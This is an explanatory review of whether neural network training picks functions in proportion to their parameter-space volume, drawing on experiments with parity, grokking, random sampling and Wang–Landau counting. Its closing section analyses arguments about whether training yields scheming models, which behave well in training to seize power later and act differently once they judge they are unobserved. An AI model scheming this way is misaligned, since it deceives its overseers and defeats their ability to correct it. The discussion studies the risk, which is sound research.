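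Parity's tiny volume would be enough to make it hard to learn from few examples, but it cannot explain some failures that Paren found. A transformer trained on new random examples at every step failed to learn parity for 12 or more bits. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 256 examples, so each of the 4,096 strings of 12 bits appeared about 625 times on average. Only parity fits all that data, so the posterior gives it a probability of 1. Guess and check would return parity or nothing, but the transformer ended up with a different function.

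The same kind of transformer reliably learned the rule for 16 bits from a fixed set of 8,000 examples, in the same number of steps. For 18 bits, the results varied with the size of the training set:

| Training examples | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |

The transformer memorised 2,400 examples but learned nothing from 80,000 in the time allowed. Given ten times as many steps, it reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data with the larger set. More varied data slowed it down. In another experiment, Paren trained transformers on a tenth of the data for the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the run and on all of it for the rest. Training on the small set for 90% of the run worked best. The posterior can't explain this because it depends only on which examples are in the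 training set, not on the order in which the network sees them.

Fully connected networks behaved more as expected. They reliably learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples and 22-bit parities from 80,000. Both kinds of network were trained with variants of Adam, because plain SGD is known to do badly on parity.

These failures don't strictly contradict the assumption about SGD, which only covers runs that fit the training data. Volume might predict which solution a network finds when it finds one, but parity shows that gradient descent can fail to make any progress towards a solution, even when it is the only one. On the other hand, when training did succeed with 16 bits, the networks had seen at most an eighth of the possible inputs, and they learned parity even though more than 2^57,000 functions fit that data. That requires a very strong bias, but nobody has measured whether parity has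 the largest volume among those functions.

### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising, which ends in a rather sudden jump in test accuracy. It happens when small transformers learn arithmetic with remainders.

The network fits the training data both before and after the jump, so the usual stopping rule would end training while it is still memorising, whereas a later stopping point would give a network that generalises. The two groups of functions can't both have most of the posterior. If the generalising functions have more volume, training still reaches the memorising ones first. If the memorising functions have more, something other than volume must move the network away from them.

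One popular explanation relies on the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Training finds a memorising solution with large weights, and weight decay then shrinks them until they reach a range in which solutions generalise. This differs from the volume explanation because weight decay pushes the network towards settings that take up very little of parameter space. For example, if a million weights are drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their norm is almost always within 0.3% of 1,000, and settings with half that norm take up practically none of the space.

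Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared the two explanations in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* For transformers learning arithmetic, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training loss and test accuracy. At low training loss, the most numerous settings generalised better than the networks ordinary training first reached. They also found no bottleneck, meaning no dip in the number of settings, between memorising and generalising. They compared the network to glass, a liquid that cools too fast to reach its most stable arrangement and then drifts towards it very slowly. They then built an optimiser that avoids the delay and reaches generalising solutions with large weights, so a small norm can't be necessary for generalisation.

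On this evidence, volume predicts which function a grokking network ends up with, but not which function it has when it first fits the data. This counts against the usual form of the assumption, which concerns the first moment of zero training error. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which training approaches the posterior if it continues for long enough, as training with Adam did on the digits.

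Fan and colleagues found that the region around their grokking network shrank throughout training, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they measured one region at a time, while Zhang and colleagues estimated total volume, and many small regions can add up to more volume than a few large ones. Both results come from small arithmetic tasks, and neither shows how often large models behave this way.

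### How the preferred rule changes with more data

More training data can also change which rule a network prefers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this as a trade-off between two costs. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can send a rule and then correct its mistakes. The total number of bits is

$$L(\text{rule}) + N \times (\text{average bits per label, given the rule})$$

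Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.8 bits to send per label, while another takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The total number of bits is smaller with the first rule for fewer than 1,500 examples and with the second for more than 1,500. The hypothesis is that a trained network switches from the first rule to the second at about that number of examples.

The team tested it by training networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's colour also gave the right answer 75% of the time. Colour is easier to learn than shape but less reliable, and networks relied on it when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more. In another version, shape was right only 85% of the time. Colour predicted the answer perfectly when combined with a column of pixels at the edge of the picture, which showed which of two colour codes applied,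 but reading the column meant memorising 100 patterns. The networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and on the patterns when they had a lot. The extra data made them worse at recognising digits in pictures without the patterns.

The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across noise levels and numbers of patterns. The real networks switched gradually, though the theory predicts a sudden change.

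Whether this result supports a simplicity prior depends on how Marty and colleagues measured the length of a rule. They trained networks on increasingly large datasets in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra bits that the networks needed for new labels before they had fully learned the feature. A rule is simple by this measure if the network learns it from few examples, which depends on everything that affects learning, including the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. The result shows that the speed at which a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when it has a choice. It does not favour either volume or the dynamics of training as the explanation.

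The same measurement could separate them. Suppose a learner predicts each new label with the posterior, by letting all the weight settings that fit the earlier examples vote in proportion to their probability. The total number of bits it needs for the labels is then exactly −log2 P(S), where P(S) is the prior probability of the weight settings that fit all the training data. In the unit with 27 settings, 18 fit the first example and 15 of those fit the second, so the total is log2(27/18) + log2(18/15) = log2(27/15), or 0.85 bits. If the bits that trained networks need matched an independent estimate of −log2 P(S) for each feature, volume would explain the switching points. If they differed, the difference would measure what training adds. Marty and colleagues did not estimate any volumes, so their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

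## Do networks found by random sampling generalise as well as trained ones?

Guess and check draws random weights until a network fits the training data, so parameter-space volume alone determines which function it returns. Comparing its networks with trained ones therefore shows how far volume can explain generalisation. In theory, guess and check generalises well if the true function has a large enough volume and there are enough examples. In most experiments, its networks do much better than chance but worse than trained ones, and it is unclear whether the difference disappears with more data.

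### Why a large volume should mean good generalisation

Suppose the true function has a volume of 2^−20, or about one in a million. Guess and check then needs at most about a million draws on average, because it stops when it draws the true function, if not before. It returns a wrong function only if one fits every training example by luck before then. A function that is wrong on 2% of inputs fits 1,000 random examples with a probability of 0.98^1,000, or about one in 600 million, so a million draws will almost certainly not include one that fits. If the function is wrong on only 1% of inputs, the probability is about one in 23,000, and a million draws could easily include a few that fit. The returned function could therefore have an error of 1%, but an error above 2% is very unlikely.

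The PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the limit that Valle Pérez and colleagues used for guess and check, makes this reasoning exact. In the realisable case, where the network can compute the true function, it limits the average error ε after m training examples:

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

The true function always fits the training data, so P(S), the volume of everything that fits the data, is at least 2^−20, and ln(1/P(S)) is at most 13.9. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the other term is ln 40,000, or 10.6. Adding the two terms and dividing by 999 gives 0.0245, which limits the average error to 2.4%.

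The table gives the limit on the average error for other volumes and training sets, again with 95% confidence.

| Volume of the true function | 32 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−20 | 49% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| 2^−200 | 99% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 2^−2,000 | almost 100% | 75% | 13% |

With 32 examples, the bound is useless even for the largest of these volumes, since guessing between two classes gives an error of 50%.

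A limit on the average error leaves room for a minority of very bad networks. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a bound for a single draw. If the true function has volume p, guess and check returns a network with an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the number of examples exceeds

$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{p} + 3\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{\varepsilon}$$

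For a volume of 2^−20, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the error is at most 2.5%, only slightly above the limit on the average. Networks with high error also quickly become rare as the number of examples grows. In the same case, networks with an error of 5% or more almost certainly fill less than 0.5% of the volume that fits 1,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, their share is around 10^−35.

Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a training method with bad results would have to favour the tiny share of the volume where networks generalise badly. Under the same bound, a method could still beat guess and check by favouring a small share of unusually good networks.

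### How large is the true function's volume?

The bounds are useful only if the true function has a large volume, and nobody can measure that volume for a realistic task. Buzaglo and colleagues instead assume that a narrow network, the teacher, computes the true function. Guess and check samples a wider network, the student, by drawing each weight uniformly from Q values, one of which is zero.

Consider networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms. The student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's weights and all its other units have an outgoing weight of zero. With d inputs, t hidden units in the teacher and s in the student, this fixes dt + s weights, so

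$$p \ge Q^{-(dt+s)}$$

Suppose there are 100 inputs, five hidden units in the teacher, 1,000 in the student and 16 possible values for each weight. Writing down all 101,000 of the student's weights takes 404,000 bits, but only 1,500 of the weights have to be right, and specifying those takes 6,000 bits. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 83,000 examples. A classical bound that counts all the student's weight settings would require 5.6 million.

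Extra width still adds to the number of weights the proof has to fix, because each spare unit needs an outgoing weight of zero. Deeper networks need more of these zeros, since a spare unit must have a zero weight to every unit that matters in the next layer. Fewer are needed if each unit has its own adjustable scaling factor, as in some common designs, because a single zero then switches the unit off. For a student with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and a teacher with 20 units in each hidden layer, the proof has to fix about 23,000 of the student's 1.1 million weights without scaling factors, but only about 6,400 with them.

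The theorem depends on redundancy, which Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate with programs stored as fixed-length bit strings and run on a machine that ignores everything after an end marker. If a program takes 20 bits including the marker, a random string starts with it once in 2^20 draws on average, however long the strings are. If we drew evenly from all valid programs without padding, short programs would have no advantage.

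We don't yet know whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how narrow a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the errors of image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet-18 (about 30% error), the teacher could have an eighth of the original number of channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. For ResNet-50 (about 25% error), it could have a twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 weights. Networks of that size can compute complicated functions, so such teachers are conceivable. But ordinary training might not find them even if they exist, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that there are none.

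Berchenko also published generalisation results in 2024 for randomly drawn trees that compute Boolean functions. Pakman and colleagues, who include Berchenko, say the "naive algorithm" in that work is equivalent to guess and check. Both lines of work treat the functions drawn before the first fit as a short list of candidates chosen without looking at the data.

### Guess and check on a handful of images

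Guess and check is so slow that researchers can run it only on tiny training sets. Randomly guessing 32 yes-or-no labels gets them all right once in 4.3 billion attempts, and each additional example doubles the number of attempts needed.

Chiang and colleagues used such small tasks when they reported that guess and check matched SGD. Pattern Search, another gradient-free training method, also matched SGD, and they concluded that generalisation does not depend much on the choice of optimiser.

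Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the match in generalisation between randomly sampled and trained networks to the starting weights and to how Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by loss.

Chiang and colleagues drew each starting weight uniformly from −1 to 1, which makes the network's outputs large. Once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny. SGD then barely changes the weights, so the boundary between the classes stays close to some of the training images.

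To measure the effect, Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy, and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check hardly changed, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the labels these networks predict.

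The loss poses a similar problem. Once a ReLU network fits its training data, scaling up its weights can make the loss as small as one likes, so losses are comparable only after rescaling. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' norms. Peleg and Hein argue that this product overstates how sensitive the output is to the input, by an amount that varies with the network's width. They instead divided by the steepest slope they found at any training or test image.

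Among networks with equal rescaled loss, guess and check improved with width under the original rescaling method but got worse under the new one. Peleg and Hein therefore relied mainly on average test accuracy, which needs no rescaling.

They also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images, but SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case.

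An unbiased learner would be wrong on half of the test images. Guess and check was wrong on 17%, and SGD with good starting weights was wrong on 4%. Volume accounts for much of the improvement over chance even with 16 examples, but networks that generalise as well as the trained ones must fill only a small share of the volume that fits the data. This is consistent with the theory, because the bounds guarantee nothing useful with so few examples.

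Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with three kinds of network and up to 32 digits or 24 photographs. Wider networks generalised better after SGD, but width made little difference to guess and check, and it did not change the probability that a random network fits the training data. This agrees with Valle Pérez and colleagues, who inferred that extra weights hardly change the volumes once a network is large enough. The benefit of width in these experiments must come from training.

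With extra depth, networks found by guess and check generalised worse, and those trained by SGD generalised the same or worse. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training images, and Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that depth makes functions more complex. But it could also happen because depth makes functions simpler. Deeper random ReLU networks can be more likely to compute nearly constant functions, which cannot separate two classes of images.

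### Borrowing a method from physics

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the Wang–Landau method to a small network that learned a spiral pattern. Physicists use this method to estimate how many arrangements of a material have a given energy. These numbers can differ by many orders of magnitude, which makes random sampling impractical for finding the rare arrangements. Among the network's weight settings with zero training error, those with very high test accuracy filled the most volume.

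Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, 2025) extended this work using a version of the method that treats the weights like the positions of molecules in a simulation. They estimated the volume of parameter space for each combination of training loss and test performance. In the published version (2026), which covers four tasks, they report that the most common networks generally did better than those found by SGD and similar methods. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one case it disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

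These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of data explains the difference, and that random sampling catches up with training as the training set grows. They tested this with the Wang–Landau method on 30, 300 and 600 examples, divided equally among ten classes.

Their networks were small image classifiers whose weights were all either −1 or 1. The base model had 75,958 weights, a deeper one had 76,282 and a wider one had 151,862. A network with N such weights has 2^N settings, all equally likely, so measuring a volume means counting settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with A correct answers on the training set and Q on the test set. The method estimates g with a random walk through the settings:

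1. Start with any setting, and set the estimate of g to 1 for every combination of A and Q. Set a factor f to 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and work out the new combination (A′, Q′).
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by f, and add one to its count of visits.
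5. When every combination has a visit count close to the average, typically at least 80% of it, reset the counts and replace f with its square root. Continue until f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose one combination has 1,000 times as many settings as another. A walk that accepted every change would visit the first about 1,000 times as often. With this method, each visit to a combination raises its estimate and makes a return less likely. The walk visits the two equally often only when the first estimate is about 1,000 times the second, which is the correct ratio. The walk therefore spends as much time on rare combinations as on common ones.

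To save time, Pakman and colleagues considered only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-percentage-point range that contained the peak. They divided the range into overlapping parts, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks exchange settings. The longest run still took 645 hours, with almost a billion steps per walk.

Among parameter settings with no training errors, the volume fell so steeply on both sides of the peak that a random draw would almost certainly land near it. The test accuracy at the peak is therefore about what random sampling would achieve.

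### Does random sampling catch up?

Pakman and colleagues compared these scores with networks that they trained using a gradient method for binary weights. They used either the full training set at each step (GD) or small batches (SGD). On handwritten digits, the base model had these test accuracies:

| Training examples | Random sampling | GD | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
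| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Gradient descent's lead over random sampling fell from 30.2 points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of training generally shrinks with more data.

But a lead in points has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. With 600 examples, random sampling was wrong on 25% of the test images, so even a perfect network could have led by only 25 points, less than the lead with 30 examples. The ratio of error rates doesn't have this limit, and by that measure GD's advantage grew. Random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as GD with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600.

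The table gives the error rate of random sampling divided by that of training for all the networks. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Data and network | GD, 30 examples | GD, 600 examples | SGD, 30 examples | SGD, 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 1.73 | 2.17 | 1.62 | 1.37 |
| Digits, deeper | 1.57 | 1.87 | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| Digits, wider | 1.71 | 2.08 | 1.65 | 1.80 |
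| Fashion-MNIST, base | 1.66 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 1.46 | 1.19 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 1.72 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.58 |

On clothing, the ratio fell in all six comparisons, so the conclusion holds by either measure. On digits, it rose in five of six. The exception is the base model with SGD. There, SGD was much less accurate than GD with 600 examples and varied more between runs. Random sampling came closer to SGD in that case partly because SGD did poorly.

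The lead in points was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 in all twelve comparisons, but most of the decrease came between 30 and 300. Between 300 and 600, the lead grew in four comparisons. On digits, it rose for the deeper network from 8.3 to 12.6 points with GD and from 6.5 to 7.1 with SGD. On clothing with SGD, it rose from 7.3 to 8.4 for the base model and from 6.1 to 6.8 for the deeper one. Scores for most of these trained networks varied by several points, so some of the increases may be noise.

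Training needed less data than random sampling. In every case, networks trained on 300 examples had higher test accuracy than random sampling reached with 600.

The peaks also became sharper as the data grew, so the networks that fit the data became more alike in test accuracy. Bad networks became rarer, which is consistent with the proof by Buzaglo and colleagues, but so did networks much better than the typical one. For the base model on digits, GD's accuracy lay outside the measured range at every training set size, so the volume of networks that good is unknown.

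Randomly sampled networks generalised worse than trained ones in every comparison, even with 600 examples, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the most common networks generally did better than trained ones. If the amount of data explains the difference between these findings, randomly sampled networks would have to match trained ones at some larger number of examples, which these experiments didn't reach. The two teams also used different networks, which may explain part of the difference.

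Some evidence from larger training sets supports Pakman and colleagues. In their work on SGD and the posterior, Mingard and colleagues found that the posterior had 2.0 times the error of trained networks with 1,000 training digits and 1.4 times with 10,000. Those figures rely on an approximation for infinitely wide networks. Nobody has sampled the posterior of an ordinary network exactly with that much data.

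Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues also found that wider networks usually did better under random sampling. The effect of depth was mixed. They attribute these differences to the particular networks and datasets. They chose binary weights to make counting possible, and do not present their networks as a model of large-scale training.

### A case where guess and check provably fails

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that guess and check can fail where gradient descent succeeds. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a network must reconstruct a matrix (a table of numbers) from partial information. The true matrix has low rank, meaning all its rows are combinations of a few rows. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row of such a matrix is 1, 2 and the second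 row starts with 2, its second entry must be 4.

The network produces the matrix by multiplying several weight matrices, possibly with an activation function in between. The number of weight matrices is the depth, and the size of the inner ones is the width. With two weight matrices and a width of 1, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so the missing entry in the example has to be 4. With a larger width, each entry is a sum of many such products. As the width grows, the entries produced by random weights behave more like independent draws from a bell curve, until the three known entries give almost no information about the fourth.

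The theorem covers networks with no activation function and those with activation functions, such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. As the width grows, the probability that guess and check returns a good network approaches the probability that a single network drawn without looking at the data is good, so fitting the training data stops helping. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Gradient descent is provably better in a two-layer network with no activation function, small starting weights and suitable measurements, because an earlier theorem guarantees that it finds the right matrix there, to a close approximation.

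Extra depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices tends to stretch one direction far more than the others. If each matrix stretched that direction 10% more than the others, 100 of them would stretch it about 14,000 times as much, and the product would be very close to a matrix of rank one. Alexander and colleagues proved that if the true matrix has rank one, the probability that guess and check fails to generalise shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. The proof requires a network with no activation function, suitable measurements, and weights rescaled to keep the size of the product fixed.

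In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, guess and check generalised worse as the networks got wider, until it was no better than an unchecked random draw. It improved as they got deeper, up to ten layers, the most that the team tested. Gradient descent generalised well throughout, though less well with a variant of ReLU that the theorems do not cover. Buzaglo and colleagues had seen a similar effect of depth in a regression problem whose true solution had a single non-zero number. Guess and check favoured such sparse solutions only in sufficiently deep networks.

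The theorem about width excludes ReLU, and its constants are unknown, so it gives no usable numbers for a particular network. It also holds fixed how closely a network must fit the data as the width grows. Requiring a closer fit might let guess and check generalise well at any given width.

The result also does not carry over directly to image classifiers. In the proof, each column of the matrix is a network's output for an input that has nothing in common with the other inputs. Photographs share features, so even an infinitely wide network gives related outputs for similar ones. The infinitely wide networks that Mingard and colleagues used to approximate the posterior had an error below 2% on digits.

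### Is the volume hypothesis an explanation?

Pakman and colleagues think the volume hypothesis is either a tautology or ill-defined as a basic explanation of generalisation, because the network and the training data do not determine which solutions are good.

In the unit with 27 weight settings, for example, the correct function takes up 80% of the volume that fits the two training examples if the true rule is "always 0", but only 7% if it is AND. The network, the weights and the training data are the same in both cases. Saying that good solutions fill most of the volume is therefore just another way of saying that guess and check usually succeeds on that task.

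Simplicity bias doesn't have this problem, because it is a property of the network and the distribution of its weights, and researchers can measure it before choosing a task. If the task is also simple in a way that suits the network, the true function has a large volume. With enough examples, the PAC-Bayes bound then implies the volume hypothesis, that most of the volume that fits the data generalises well, so this account doesn't need to assume it.

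The theorems have the same structure. Buzaglo and colleagues start from a narrow teacher, show that it leaves most of the student's weights free, and derive good generalisation from the resulting volume. In matrix factorisation, good solutions become more common with depth because deep products tend towards rank one, and Alexander and colleagues chose a true matrix of rank one.

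## Can the argument predict whether training produces a scheming model?

An AI model schemes if it behaves well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train AIs that pursue goals and are sophisticated enough to scheme. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra compares the developers to a child who has inherited a company and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help and others want the company for themselves, but both try to make a good impression.

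A schemer and a well-meaning model can therefore fit the training data equally well, so the data alone don't determine which one training produces. Image classifiers posed the same problem, since many functions fitted the training images but few worked on new ones. If training picks functions in proportion to their volume, the chance of getting a schemer depends on how much of parameter space schemers occupy.

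### Counting goals and measuring their length

Carlsmith describes a counting argument that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. To do well in training without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing the task its developers set, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. For example, a model that wants as many gold coins as possible over the next century has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it from collecting them. Among the possible models that do well in training, there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith himself relies on a looser version, which he admits is not especially principled. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a reason to think that training avoids it.

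Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) links the count to simplicity. It assumes that training is thorough enough for every successful model to understand exactly what its developers want, and it divides the complexity of a model into three parts:

$$\text{complexity of model} \approx \text{world model} + \text{optimiser} + \text{goal}$$

The world model is the model's information about the world, and the optimiser is its method for finding ways to reach a goal. All successful models need both, so Hubinger compares only the goals. A model with the developers' aims built in must contain a full description of them. A model that looks up what the developers want needs a reliable description of where to look. A schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, because it can work out while running that it should, for now, do what the developers want. If the developers'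 aims are complicated enough, the schemer has the shortest description.

A schemer's extra reasoning makes it slower, so a preference for fast computation would count against it. Hubinger doubts this will help much, because such a preference seems to harm generalisation. In one translation experiment, the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text.

This argument assumes that training reaches much the same result by any route. Hubinger leaned slightly towards that view in 2022, partly because of Mingard and colleagues' work on SGD and the posterior. His separate argument for the case where the route matters does not depend on volume.

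Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down a model's algorithm, while Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for it. Neither measure is the same as parameter-space volume. A model that uses fewer parameters for its goal has more left for other things that earn reward, and Carlsmith finds this the most convincing reason for training to favour simple goals.

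### The same count predicts overfitting

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that this kind of counting leads to an absurd conclusion. More functions overfit than generalise, because a network must compute a fairly specific function to be right about new examples, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them. By the same reasoning, we should therefore expect training to produce a network that overfits.

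One example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. That number has about 430 million digits. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets at least half of the other problems right, yet trained networks do generalise on this task.

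Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. They reject the principle in general, and put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. In terms of volume, their parody assumes that all functions have equal shares of parameter space. That is true of the model with one weight per possible input, but not of ordinary networks.

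Hubinger agreed that the count in the parody fails, but denied ever counting functions. He said that one has to count algorithms or weight settings, and gave the example of fitting points that lie on a line. There are countless ways to memorise the points, but countless programs also compute the line, since anyone can pad a short program with comments or other junk.

A commenter suggested thinking of the network as a one-megabyte file, which holds eight million bits. If memorising the training data takes half of the file, the rest can vary in 2^4,000,000 ways. If a program of 1,000 bytes computes the correct rule, the rest of the file can vary in 2^7,992,000 ways, so the rule has far more volume than memorisation.

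Belrose and Pope also parodied the simplicity argument by arguing that a network that overfits could give the same answer to every new problem, which seems simpler than adding. This parody is weaker because a description has to cover the whole function, including the answers to the training problems. If the 992 training problems are a random selection, just listing them takes about 17,900 bits, much more than a program for addition needs. A schemer needs no such list if it can recognise training from general knowledge.

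Both sides came to agree that counting every function equally is the wrong way to predict what a network learns. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the actual parameter space, but that we don't understand it well enough to do so effectively. One of his critics described their own position as basically the same. Belrose would weight parameter settings by their probability at initialization, but would not call the result a counting argument, because it no longer relies on indifference.

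They still disagreed about what the original argument had counted. The critic pointed out that Hubinger's talk included only one model with the developers' aims built in. That makes no sense as a count of weight settings, since many settings compute the same function. They also disagreed about whether arguments based on program length apply to networks at all. Belrose objected that training adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure, size and running time, and does not search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger thinks arguments from program length capture some important facts about generalisation and clearly get others wrong.

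### Scheming is a large set of functions

To apply the volume argument to scheming, we have to weigh behaviours instead of single functions. The research group EleutherAI describes the hypothesis in this form: the odds of ending in one region of parameter space instead of another are roughly the ratio of the regions' volumes. Let A be the set of functions that fit the training data and count as scheming, and let B be the set of all other functions that fit. Then the odds of a schemer are

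$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(B \mid S)} = \frac{\sum_{f \in A} P(f)}{\sum_{f \in B} P(f)}$$

Schemers can differ in their goals, in when they stop cooperating and in what they do afterwards, so A contains an enormous number of functions. Suppose one well-behaved function has a volume of 2^−100 and 2^30 schemers have a volume of 2^−120 each. Each schemer is about a million times less likely than the well-behaved function, but the schemers' combined volume is 2^−90, about a thousand times that of the well-behaved function. B also contains many functions, since two helpful models can word the same answer differently, so their volumes must be added up too.

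Hubinger avoids the sums by comparing only the simplest model of each kind, which he says is a good approximation for priors that favour simplicity. *Sets Have Simple Members* (Epstein and Levin, 2011) supports this for the universal prior, in which an object's probability is about 2^−K. It proves that a set's total probability is close to that of its simplest member, unless the set contains a lot of information about which programs halt. No program can compute this information in general, so such sets are unusual.

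The result is plausible because we can describe some member of a likely set by its position in a short list of typical outputs. If random programs produce a member of the set one time in a thousand, a list of 8,000 typical outputs almost certainly contains one, and giving its position takes only 13 bits. So under the universal prior, 2^30 complex schemers could outweigh everything simpler only if they formed an exotic set.

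A network does not have the universal prior. *The EL Theorem* (2019) covers other computable distributions, and shows that any non-exotic set with a large share of the probability contains a simple member. But that member may have little of the set's probability. In the model with one binary weight for each of 128 inputs, the functions that output 1 on the first input have half of the volume. The simplest of them, "always 1", has a volume of 2^−128. Estimating the set's volume from this function alone would give a result too small by a factor of 2^127.

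The sum still matters in ordinary networks, though they are less extreme. In Mingard and colleagues' networks with a strong simplicity bias, each level of complexity had about the same total volume. To estimate how likely scheming is in such a network, we would need to know what share of the volume at every level belongs to schemers.

Belrose and Pope gave a reason to expect a small share. They argued that networks tend to compute functions whose outputs change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when subtle signs suggest it is no longer being tested. The theorems about random networks support the first claim. However, any useful language model must react to small changes, such as the word "not", so the training data have already ruled out functions that never do. It is unclear how much more sensitivity scheming requires.

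It is also hard to say which functions belong to A. Carlsmith defines scheming by a model's reasons, and models with different reasons can give identical outputs on any list of inputs that offers no chance to gain power. Belrose and Pope regard goals as summaries of behaviour, so for them a difference in goals that could never affect behaviour has no practical consequences. On their view, the list of inputs must include situations in which a schemer would act. Hubinger thinks developers could catch some early schemers by staging such situations, but that this will stop working once models can tell when they are being tested.

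### What 50 parameters are worth

Carlsmith estimated how many parameters a simple goal could save. If at most 1% of a trillion parameters represent concepts like honesty, and the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average. But a schemer also needs these concepts to represent what its developers want, so a simple goal can save parameters only in the pointer, the part of the model that marks one of its concepts as the goal.

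Suppose the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list. If the developers' goal is number 12,634, a pointer to it takes 14 bits, while a pointer to one of the first 100 concepts takes at most 7. If the list has 2^50 concepts, an efficient pointer takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest goal would need at most about 50 fewer parameters than a model with the developers' goal, which is one 20-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith considers it plausible that the real difference is very small.

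That makes sense if a simple goal helps by freeing parameters for other work, because 50 more parameters would hardly improve a trillion-parameter model. But if training selects by volume, the size of the rest of the model doesn't matter. Each bit that a model leaves free doubles its volume, so a saving of 50 bits multiplies the odds by

$$2^{50} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$$

This conversion, which Carlsmith does not make, turns a negligible share of the model's capacity into odds of about a quadrillion to one in favour of scheming. Hubinger also describes the gap in bits. He says a 10-bit disadvantage for well-meaning models would be fairly easy to overcome, while a 10,000-bit disadvantage might require a fundamental change in training. Those figures correspond to factors of about 1,000 and 10^3,010 on the volume reading.

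The factor of 2^50 depends on assumptions that may well be false:

- Training follows volume closely enough for such a factor to survive. The experiments on SGD tested this only on small tasks, and mostly for functions that were fairly likely to begin with.
- Each parameter saved is worth one bit. If each had to be right to three bits, the saving would be 150 bits. If many settings of the same parameters pointed to the same concept, it would be smaller.
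- The models are otherwise equal. Carlsmith notes that a schemer may need extra parameters to reason about when to cooperate, and 50 bits of additional machinery would cancel the advantage.
- Both models fit the data equally well. In a posterior based on a million examples, a schemer would lose the whole advantage if its average loss were higher by just 0.000035 nats.
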